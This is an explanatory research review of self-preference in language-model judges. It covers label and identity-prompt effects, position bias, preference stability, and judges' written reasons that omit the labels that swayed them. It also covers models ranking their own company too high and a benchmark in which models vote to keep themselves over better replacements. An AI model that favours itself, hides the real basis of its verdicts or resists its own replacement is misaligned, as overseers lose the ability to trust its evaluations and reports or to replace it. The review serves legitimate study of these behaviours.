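Labelling a text as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points. Actual authorship added only 0.02, and the interaction between the two was −0.01, so a false claim of authorship raised the score about as much as a true one. The label raised scores on all four qualities, from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality.

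The +0.02 difference is weak evidence about the own-text effect, because the researchers matched the pairs on the judge's own scores. If a judge had overrated its own sets by a full point, the matching would have paired them with sets it rated just as highly, and the difference would have disappeared. The blind experiment better tests whether authorship matters without a label.

The lack of an interaction suggests that these judges either believed the false labels or responded to the words without forming any belief about them. In the first case they resemble Heimson, who believes he is Hume. The scores would be the same in both cases.

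### How the ten judges differ

The table shows how far each label moved a judge's average score from its blind score for the same sets. The first column of numbers is the gap in blind scores between the judge's own sets and other models' sets, before any correction for quality.

| Judge | Blind gap | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
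| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the label "your own selection" than under "another language model", but the gap arose in different ways. Six judges raised their scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. For Claude and DeepSeek, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease. Llama lowered its scores under both labels, but less under the first.

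Averaged over the ten judges, the own label raised scores by 0.15 points and the other label lowered them by 0.28. About two thirds of the own-label effect therefore comes from lower scores for work by "another language model". That phrase identifies the selector as a machine, while "your own selection" doesn't mention machines. If judges mark down machine work in general, as Marioriyad and colleagues' ranking suggests, part of the effect is not self-favouritism. A third label such as "a person's selection" would help measure how much.

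The smaller Qwen model scored its own sets 0.90 points lower than other models' sets when it judged blind, possibly because its own were worse. Yet it responded to the labels more strongly than any other judge. Its response to the label "your own selection" therefore didn't depend on liking the sets it had actually chosen.

### Research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first rewrote all of them in a similar style. The judges then scored pairs of proposals that they had rated about equally without labels, this time on a scale of one to ten.

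| Quality | Own-label effect |
|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.244 |
| Excitement | +0.206 |
| Overall | +0.196 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 (not significant) |
| Feasibility | −0.116 |

Actual authorship again made no significant difference. The lower feasibility scores count against the idea that the word "own" simply triggers praise, because praise should raise every score. The judges may represent their own ideas as bold but hard to carry out, which would be a self-model with some content. Or a judge that rates a proposal as more novel, for whatever reason, may also expect it to be harder to carry out. Chae and colleagues' data don't distinguish between these explanations.

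### Giving a model a name

A researcher can change which model the judge takes itself to be, instead of labelling the text. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) did this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, which used about 41,000 queries in 72 experiments on eight models.

Most of the experiments used a word-association task. The model receives a list of words and the names of two models, and writes one of the names after each word. Half the words are pleasant, such as "love", "wonderful" and "smart", and half are unpleasant, such as "war", "agony" and "dumb". The score is the share of words the model assigns in its own favour, meaning pleasant words to itself and unpleasant words to its rival. An even split gives 50%.

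GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured themselves when used through their public websites, with scores between 86.7% and 98.4%. Lehr and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same task through the API, which lets software send requests to a model directly. Its scores fell to 51.3% against Claude and 52.7% against Gemini, neither significantly different from chance.

The standard deviations around those averages were 0.46 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5, so most answers must have strongly favoured one model or the other when dividing the pleasant words. But GPT-4o didn't consistently favour itself.

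Lehr and colleagues suspected that the model couldn't identify which side was its own. On the website, a hidden instruction called the system prompt apparently begins "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI," but the API request had no such instruction. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API which version of Claude they were, both readily answered Claude 2.0.

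GPT-4 may not have known its own name in the label swap either, a problem that Chae and colleagues' label, "your own selection", avoids.

The researchers next added one sentence to the system prompt, giving the model either its true identity or the rival's. They also ran a version of the task that contrasted words such as "I" and "mine" with "they" and "theirs", to check whether the model connected the name with itself. Both scores in the table are for the model's true name, so a score near zero means the model favoured the rival or identified with it.

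| Model and rival | True identity: "me" words | True identity: pleasant words | Rival's identity: "me" words | Rival's identity: pleasant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 98.1% | 94.3% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 98.9% | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 81.0% | 98.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 76.9% | 89.5% | 4.3% | 11.8% |

Each model favoured itself again when told its true identity, and favoured the rival in three of the four cases when told it was the rival. In the fourth case, Gemini was told "You are ChatGPT" and divided both the "me" words and the pleasant words almost equally between the two names. Its self-identification and its favouritism had both shifted only partly.

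Reputation can't easily explain these results, since Gemini's reputation should affect GPT-4o's answers equally whichever name GPT-4o has been given. Lehr and colleagues tested this further with an invented model, Kingo. Models told they were Kingo favoured it, though they could have learned nothing about it in training. They also favoured Ramp AI, the invented company said to have trained it.

The identity prompt also changed the models' opinions of real companies. GPT-4o's score for OpenAI over Google was 97.9% when it was told it was ChatGPT and 10.0% when it was told it was Gemini. Opinions of the companies' chief executives changed less. Gemini favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over Anthropic's Dario Amodei in about 97% of its word choices when told it was Gemini and 96% when told it was Claude, a difference that could be due to chance. Lehr and colleagues also report that the main pattern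 appeared in Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models, although the false identity sometimes weakened the favouritism without reversing it.

### Job candidates, software and a medical chatbot

Word associations may not affect decisions, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three invented cases. In one, a job candidate believed that one model would revolutionise life on Earth and that its rival was overrated. In the others, a software firm was considering a security product and a hospital was considering a medical chatbot, each powered by one of the two models. The models answered on seven-point scales.

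The table shows the average rating for the option linked to the model's true name minus the rating for the option linked to its rival. The rival is Gemini for GPT-4o and GPT for Gemini.

| Model | Case | True identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Job candidate | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | Security software | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Medical chatbot | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Job candidate | +0.06 | −0.18 |
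| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Security software | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Medical chatbot | −0.06 | −0.33 |

Across 24 comparisons, including further tests with Claude as the rival, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20. Changing the assigned identity moved the ratings in the predicted direction in all 12 pairs of comparisons, and the shift was significant in 11.

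These cases are closer than grading to the choices that would reveal a preference, but expected quality could still explain them. The hospital's chatbot is only as safe as the model that powers it, so a model that believes it is reliable may rate a chatbot built on itself as safer without caring whether that chatbot wins the contract. The job candidate is a better test in this respect, because admiring a particular chatbot has little to do with being good at client management.

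### Why small gaps can have huge effect sizes

Most of the rating gaps are below 0.3 points, yet Lehr and colleagues describe many of the effects as large. They use Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

$$d=\frac{M_1-M_2}{s}$$

When GPT-4o was given Gemini's identity, it rated the GPT-powered security software 5.601 and the Gemini-powered version 5.877. The difference is 0.276 and the standard deviation is about 0.183, so the effect size $d$ is about 1.5 in absolute value. Psychologists usually call a $d$ of 0.8 large.

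In a study of people, the standard deviation mostly reflects differences between people. Here the same model answered almost the same prompt 240 times. Only the question order and random token sampling varied, and averaging the answers to several questions reduced that variation. A large $d$ therefore means the model repeated a small difference very consistently.

In Chae and colleagues' study, the own-label effect on dimensionality was 0.57 points, twice the gap for the security software. But ten judges of differing strictness scored hundreds of different sets, so the standard deviation of the scores was about 1.6 and $d$ would be only about 0.35.

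The word-association task produced even more extreme values. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o assigned 94.3% of the words in GPT's favour against Gemini, for a $d$ of 2.1. As Gemini, it assigned 0.2% in GPT's favour, for a $d$ of −37.5. The two scores are almost equally far from 50%, but $d$ divides that distance by the standard deviation, so it can grow without limit as answers become more uniform. The standard deviation was 0.211 as ChatGPT and 0.013 as Gemini, where the model gave nearly the same answer every time.

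Lehr and colleagues also give a measure that avoids this problem. Across the three cases, the ratings favoured the option that matched the assigned identity 65.6% of the time. That could determine the choice between two equally good products, but the study doesn't show whether it would outweigh a real difference in a candidate's experience or a product's safety record.

### Do priming and role-play explain it?

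Lehr and colleagues argue that neither priming nor role-play explains their results. If priming were the explanation, the name "ChatGPT" in the prompt would make the model favour ChatGPT whether or not it identifies with the name. They tested this with other prompts containing the name, such as "You are not ChatGPT". These prompts didn't produce the same preference for GPT, and often strengthened the preference for the other model.

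This is good evidence against priming by the name alone. It is less clear why the models favour the other name, since a model that isn't ChatGPT isn't necessarily Gemini. They may have inferred their identity from the two names in the task, or treated the word "not" as a reason to give ChatGPT the unpleasant words. The second explanation would require them to understand the sentence, but not to have a self-model.

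The role-play account is that the model answers as a character called ChatGPT would. Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, reasoning that a model playing a role would now play a neutral one. Gemini's favouritism didn't change and GPT-4o's fell only slightly. This is only weak evidence against role-play, because a model can fail to follow the instruction for many reasons, and it could also play a biased character who claims to be fair.

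Lehr and colleagues also replaced the model names with words such as "me" and "them" and removed the system prompt. Both GPT-4o and Gemini strongly favoured "me", and the researchers argue that no role was involved because they had assigned none. However, developers train chat models to answer as an assistant, so a model may have a character to play even without a system prompt. Human writing may also link "me" with pleasant words more often than "them", and a model could reproduce that pattern without applying "me" to itself. The experiments therefore rule out a simple form of priming, but role-play remains a serious possibility.

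### Self-model, character or cue?

"Your own selection" raised the scores of story constraints, while "You are ChatGPT" changed word associations, opinions of companies and ratings of medical software. This variety makes it unlikely that the models had merely learned to follow one phrase, such as "your own", with praise. But several different cues could have produced these results. A model told it was "trained by OpenAI" might infer that OpenAI runs the service and, if it was trained to please, flatter the company for that reason. A researcher could check this with a prompt that says the user works for OpenAI and gives the model no identity. If the model then favoured OpenAI just as strongly, the result could be explained without the model's own identity.

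The self-model explanation fits the Kingo result well. The model had to connect "you" with a new name, connect that name with a company, and use both connections in a task that the prompt didn't mention. This is reasonable evidence of a self-model, though one false sentence was usually enough to replace that self-model.

Role-play predicts almost the same results, because a model playing Kingo also has to keep track of who Kingo is and what belongs to it. The two explanations would predict different results if the prompt described Kingo as a model that always underrates its own work. If the model then gives Kingo the unpleasant words, it is following the description. If it still gives Kingo the pleasant ones, it probably links whatever it takes to be itself with good qualities by default.

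The reversals rule out a fixed loyalty to the model's real name, because GPT-4o favoured Gemini once it had Gemini's identity. A preference for itself, whichever model it took itself to be, would produce the same reversal, and so would a convincing performance as Gemini.

A researcher could help separate these possibilities by measuring whether the label "your own selection" activates Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship vector, then removing the vector while the judge scores the set. If that label no longer changed the scores but others, such as "an expert's selection", still did, its effect would depend on the model's representation of its own authorship and not just on the presence of a label.

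## Does the favouritism hold when the question is framed differently?

A judge that prefers its own text should keep choosing it when a researcher changes something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first. Language models often fail such tests, including ones that don't involve their own text.

### Swapping the order

Panickssery and colleagues counted how often a judge chose a different summary when they swapped the order of the two. GPT-4 did so in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. These figures are averages over both news datasets and seem to include questions about authorship as well as quality.

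A judge might switch because the summaries are hard to tell apart, so that any small change tips the verdict. Or it might favour a slot, for instance by picking whichever text comes first. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies whether judges favour models from their own family, gives a way to distinguish these cases. Suppose a judge picks the text it favours with probability $r$ each time, and the slot has no influence. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability

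$$2r(1-r)\le 0.5$$

Now suppose the judge ignores the texts and picks the first slot with probability $q$. It ends up with different texts whenever it picks the same slot twice, which has probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2\ge 0.5$$

A Gemma judge in the study switched 78.8% of the time. Close calls alone can't produce that rate, but a judge that picks the first slot 88% of the time would. By the same arithmetic, Llama 2's 89% corresponds to picking one slot about 94% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 58% to picking one slot 70% of the time. GPT-4's 25% is low enough that either close calls or a mild tendency to pick one slot could have caused it, and the rate alone can't show which.

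Averaging over both orders cancels the influence of position, but it also hides how the judge arrived at its score. Suppose a judge picks the first text in 88% of its verdicts and its own text in the other 12%. It votes for its own text 100% of the time when that text comes first and 12% when it comes second, for an average of 0.56. A judge that ignores position and leans very slightly towards its own text would also score 0.56. The position-following judge always favours its own text when it decides by content, which happens in only 12% of its verdicts.

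Panickssery and colleagues also discarded every pair on which the judge switched. Self-preference persisted in the remaining pairs, but at the reported average switching rate, only about one pair in nine remains for Llama 2. Those are probably the pairs with the clearest difference in quality.

Some newer judges also strongly favour one slot. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a collection of news summaries. It picked the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 such verdicts and was more balanced, with 68 for the second slot and 38 for the first.

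The direction of the position bias can also change. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot in 273 of its 329 order-dependent verdicts, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The prompt or the task must affect which slot a model favours.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges and found that larger models and reasoning models tended to have less slot bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of votes for the first slot was within 0.2 percentage points of half, while Qwen 3 8B's was 19.2 points away. But a judge with no overall slot bias can still change many verdicts when the answers are reordered, if the changes go equally in both directions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of rubric-based scoring, the judge with the least order bias still changed its top-ranked answer 21–38% of the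 time when the order changed.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the order in which two answers are shown affects a judge's verdict most when the answers are close in quality. Researchers who study self-favouritism deliberately look for such pairs, so they should expect many verdicts to change when the order is swapped, even if the judge does have a preference for its own answers.

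### Scoring instead of choosing

A judge that scores texts one at a time, rather than comparing two, can't favour one because it comes first or second. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference in this format, while Llama 2 gave similar scores to every source. The direction of GPT-4's favouritism was therefore the same in both formats, but its size is hard to compare between them.

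Two formats can also give different results even if the judge's ranking stays the same. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had models review papers by comparing them and by rating them separately. Comparison matched human scores better, but this advantage disappeared after an adjustment for where each method's scores fell. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well. Likewise, a judge that gives nearly every text a 6 or a 7 may show little favouritism when scoring texts but much more when choosing between them.

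### Asking the judge to reason first

Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, reduces self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, which subtracts the judge's votes for other models' wrong answers from its votes for its own wrong answers. The table shows this surplus in percentage points, for immediate verdicts and then for verdicts after reasoning.

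| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | +0.3 → −12.2 | +1.0 → +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → +4.4 | +23.3 → +9.7 | +9.0 → +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.4 → +18.9 | +10.3 → −4.8 | +6.6 → +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → +18.4 | +12.9 → +10.3 | +6.9 → +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +12.4 → +8.3 | +17.1 → +10.3 | +0.5 → +2.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't reduce the bias consistently, and the maths results support this. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B's surplus on maths went from slightly negative to strongly positive. The model may have worked through the problem again, made the same mistake and chosen the answer that agreed with it.

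They also say that self-preference rose on MMLU. The uncorrected figures did rise for four of the five judges, but the surplus fell for all five. After reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers slightly more often (68.2%, up from 65.4%), while its votes for other models' wrong answers rose from about 42% to 58.5%. On these figures, reasoning made it less biased towards itself but worse at judging. The comparison is rough because this judge has 58 wrong answers in the table for immediate verdicts and 591 in the table for reasoned ones.

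### Are models' preferences stable in general?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of possible outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

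The left side is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ converts the gap in utility into a probability. If the average utilities are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses $x$ about 84% of the time. The other 16% of its choices count as random variation around a stable ranking.

This equation described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in fewer than 1% of the triples tested, whereas random choices would produce such a cycle 25% of the time. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same across seven languages, misspelt prompts and different wordings of the question. This coherence may not extend to grading, since *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* cites evidence that model judges have circular preferences.

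Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reach a much more sceptical conclusion. They asked five models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the format. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer's text instead of its number, often moved the responses by more than the standard deviation between countries. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain much of this movement.

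The models also evaluated pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Rating the letters separately instead of comparing them changed the results significantly for three of the six contrasts, as did asking for reasoning first.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues checked stability with correlations, which don't change when every answer shifts by the same amount. If a new format raises three utilities from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is still perfect, but Khan and colleagues would count that as a change. Their cover letters also differed mainly in tone, whereas many of the outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list differ enormously.

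The two teams disagree more directly about forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced an unequal ranking with a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. GPT-4o may have been indifferent, or it may have learned that ranking lives by nationality is unacceptable. Khan and colleagues didn't retest Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

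Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite it tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders, which counts such answers as a tie, made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This improvement shows that the answers driven by position contained little information about the outcomes. But a simple habit of picking one position in close calls would give the same result, so we can't conclude that the models use position to express indifference. Allowing judges to answer that the options are tied would be a better test of that.

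### The same game as a currency trade

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a pot of money to offer another. In their version, the first player keeps the whole pot if the other refuses, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference.

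The role given to the model mattered much more. Llama 4 Scout offered about 1% of the pot when it advised the first player and about 45% when it was the first player. Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader decides what discount to offer a buyer and receives the full price if the buyer refuses. The best selfish choice is still to offer nothing, and both Llama 4 models now offered nothing.

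Cook and colleagues conclude that the models have structured preferences that depend on context. Their disguised versions are a severe test because they were found through a lot of trial and error. The models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly by making them less likely to draw on research about the dictator game. If so, some of the original generosity came from repeating what that research says. But a preference for sharing fairly with another person needn't apply to a currency trade, and people also give less when the other party is more distant or anonymous.

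Judging prompts are easy to recognise, since many tell the model to act as an impartial judge. Training may have taught the model what such a judge would say. A researcher could disguise the task by presenting the two texts as email drafts and asking the model to send one.

### How much instability can a preference survive?

People would fail a test that allowed no change in their answers. The order of options affects their choices, and Khan and colleagues cite evidence that people judge options differently side by side than one at a time, and differently again when they have to justify their answer. Some instability is therefore compatible with having preferences. None of these studies gave people and models the same reframed questions, so they can't show that models are less stable in general.

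Random variation in a judge's choices is easier to reconcile with a preference than a systematic reversal is. A judge that picks its own text in seven out of ten identical trials may have a weak preference, which more trials would measure more precisely. In a systematic reversal, the judge's usual choice flips each time the researcher changes an irrelevant detail, and more trials only confirm this. The average rate at which the judge picks its own text then depends on how often the researcher used each version.

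Even a systematic reversal can hide a preference, if the irrelevant detail simply has more influence. Take $p_1$ and $p_2$ again, the probabilities that the judge votes for its own text when it comes first and second. Converting both to log-odds, $L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, separates the pull of the text, $d$, from the pull of the first slot, $s$:

$$d=\frac{L(p_1)+L(p_2)}{2},\qquad s=\frac{L(p_1)-L(p_2)}{2}$$

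If $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.6, then $d$ is 1.3 and $s$ is 0.9. The judge votes for its own text in both orders, though less reliably in one. If $p_2$ is 0.3 instead, $d$ falls to about 0.7 and $s$ rises to 1.5. The judge still leans towards its own text, but this preference is too weak to outweigh the order of the answers and would matter little in practice.

Feasibility and novelty are different qualities, so opposite label effects on those two scores aren't a sign that the favouritism is unstable. GPT-4o's inconsistent word associations through the API aren't a sign of that either, if the model had no information about which name was its own.

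A researcher could test self-favouritism by calculating $d$ for several prompts that word the same choice differently. If $d$ is positive for one prompt and near zero for the rest, the favouritism is only a response to that prompt. If $d$ is positive and about the same for all of them, the judge has a stable tendency to choose its own text, though this could still come from favouring familiar wording.

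## Does it match what models say about themselves?

If a judge keeps choosing its own text however a researcher words the question, and also says that it values its own work, that would count in favour of a preference. A mere pull towards familiar wording wouldn't particularly lead a model to describe itself as partial.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. As *Alignment Revisited* (2025) points out, stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a judge prefers its own work. Because training taught it to disclaim wishes and a self, the model would deny this 95% of the time if it had the preference and 99% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance after a denial is

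$$P(\text{preference}\mid\text{denial})=\frac{0.2\times 0.95}{0.2\times 0.95+0.8\times 0.99}\approx 0.19$$

The denial barely changes the estimate, whereas an admission would raise it to 56%. These numbers are invented, and an admission would be much weaker evidence if the model had learned to play a boastful character.

### Do judges mention the label?

Judges often give a reason for their verdict, which is a self-report about what influenced it. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, checked whether these reasons mention a source label that changed the verdict. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text came with a sentence attributing it to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, and the judges saw every pair again with these labels swapped.

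GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first story 62% of the time, so at least 16 of its 100 verdicts changed. Gemini's figure fell from 83% to 61%. Across all the source labels, the shifts ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points. In their written reasons, the judges never mentioned the labels and cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

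In most pairs the label probably made no difference, so the judges were accurate in leaving it out of their reasons. But they also left it out when it had determined the verdict. This may be partly because the reply format put the verdict before the reason. A model that picks a winner first and then writes a plausible justification would produce the same result.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six judges and more kinds of label. The judges still mentioned the source in at most about 2% of their reasons. But when labels dated one Reddit answer to 1950 and the other to 2025, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted towards the newer text, by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, they mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of their reasons, although the shifts were almost as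 large.

These models can therefore mention a label, but whether they do depends on the task. Training to disclaim a self can't explain why a model doesn't mention a date. A judge's failure to mention authorship is therefore poor evidence that authorship had no influence, and equally poor evidence that the judge is hiding a preference. Neither study used a label such as "your own". Researchers could test self-favouritism directly by collecting written reasons under Chae and colleagues' label, "your own selection".

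### Do models recommend themselves?

Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the companies for uses such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. On average, the models ranked their own company 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to moving it up one place in one ranking out of five. All three companies' models did this, OpenAI's most strongly.

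Such advice is closer to everyday use than a grading test, and it is a stated attitude that could influence what a customer buys. But a model may have read more about its own company's products than about others, and its developer may have trained it to describe those products favourably. Benchmarks also leave out price and reliability, so a model's ranking can differ from them for good reasons, though it would be a coincidence if those reasons favoured each model's own company.

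Recommending its developer's products also isn't the same as a model favouring itself. GPT-4o's opinions of companies changed with the name in its prompt, so a researcher could repeat the audit while telling each model that a rival company made it. If the extra 0.2 positions moved to the rival's products, the model's assumed identity would explain them better than what it had learned about particular products.

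### Would a model vote for its own replacement?

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests models for inconsistent decisions rather than asking about their motives, because training may have taught them to deny any wish to survive. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company must decide whether to replace its current AI system with a candidate that scores up to 5% better on standard tests. The model makes the decision twice from the same figures, once as the current system and once as the candidate.

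The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model votes to keep the current system when the model is that system, and to replace that system when the model is the candidate. The rate ranged from 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Migliarini and colleagues write that most instruction-tuned models exceed 60%, but in their table only five of the 23 models do, and the median is 41.6%.

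Migliarini and colleagues assume that a rational model would never vote for itself in both roles, but a model that tossed a coin in each role would do so 25% of the time. It would vote against itself in both roles just as often. They report that this second pattern is extremely rare, so random choice explains little of the higher rates.

A tendency to agree could explain more. One of the benchmark's closing questions is whether the best course is "to stick with your system". If the candidate gets a similar question, a model with this tendency will seem to protect itself in both roles. The benchmark uses 73 closing questions, which reduces this problem if enough of them are phrased the other way round.

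A neutral role helps to show which of the two decisions is distorted. When the candidate was only slightly better, gpt-oss-20b as an outside adviser mostly agreed with its own verdict as the current system, which was to keep that system. When the candidate was clearly better, the adviser agreed with the candidate. Models reversed their verdicts most often when the gap was small. In those cases, for this model at least, the inconsistency comes mainly from the candidate favouring its own installation rather than from the current system resisting replacement. The term "self-preservation" describes resisting replacement better than it describes favouring one's own installation.

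The models' arguments changed with their role. When cast as the current system, they cited switching costs and "proven reliability", which the scenario hadn't mentioned. When cast as the candidate, they dismissed such costs and described the same small gain as a major advantage. These explanations, like the judges' written reasons, seem to be chosen to support the verdict, so they are poor evidence of what produced it.

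The rate also depended on how the prompt described the replacement. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate was 76.6%, rising to 81.4% when the prompt mentioned a competitor and falling to 67.9% when it described the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one. A direct instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32.1%. When Migliarini and colleagues used real model names and real test results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including models with worse results, so its low rate may reflect deference more than sound judgment.

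This benchmark concerns continued operation, not text quality. A model could argue for staying in service and still grade its own essays fairly, or accept replacement and still overrate them. The results show that an assigned role can change a model's decisions, but not that the same tendency produces self-favouritism in judging.

### Which self would the model be preserving?

Whether replacement counts as a loss depends on what the model takes itself to be. Researchers have tested this by giving models a description of their identity and asking them to rate switching to others. In one set of tests with 13 models, the descriptions defined the model as the current conversation, its trained weights, all its running copies, its whole model family, a lasting character, or a system that includes its tools and memory.

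Models given one of these six descriptions chose it as their favourite between 75% and 96% of the time. Models told only their name and that they were an AI assistant preferred to switch 84% of the time. When starting from that minimal description, 11 of the 13 models rated the lasting character highest. In a related test, models gave their lowest ratings to a description that contradicted itself.

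Most models will adopt any of several sensible identities and then say they prefer it to the alternatives. This apparent preference for themselves may be little more than agreement with the prompt, which stated that it defined their identity. Training also influences the answers. For example, several Claude models favoured descriptions that expressed great uncertainty about the model's nature, an attitude Anthropic encourages.

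These tests matter for judging because they affect what counts as a model's "own text". A model that identifies with its trained weights can regard an answer from an earlier run as its own, but one that identifies with the current conversation has no reason to. The second model could be indifferent to that answer and still prefer its own work.

### Does the attitude follow the behaviour?

People sometimes change their opinions to fit what they have just done. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), psychologists tested whether GPT-4o does the same. It wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and give its true opinion of Putin on four seven-point scales.

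In the second of two experiments, which had 900 runs, half the prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The other half said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table shows GPT-4o's average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated subject | −0.10 | +0.01 |
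| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between answers given after positive and negative essays was 1.76 standard deviations without a choice and 2.32 with one. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's tone may carry over into later answers, which would explain the gap when there was no choice. They argue that this can't explain why offering a choice widens the gap, and they see the increase as a sign of a functional counterpart to a human self. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, didn't account for the increase.

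Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first experiment with an essay supplied by either GPT-4o or the user. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases, so GPT-4o didn't need to have written the essay for its opinion to change. This undermines the comparison with people who adjust their views to fit their own actions. But Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment that varied the choice, so their data don't explain its result. They suggest it may be another case of a small prompt change having a large effect. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had never claimed the model was sentient, and offered new data against the critics' evidence.

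The comparison with humans is uncertain. A replication with students in many laboratories, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, found that writing an essay changed opinions but having a choice made no difference. GPT-4o may have matched the textbook account of human behaviour better than the students did. It could have learned that account from psychology texts, in which case the effect of choice would be evidence about its training data rather than about a self.

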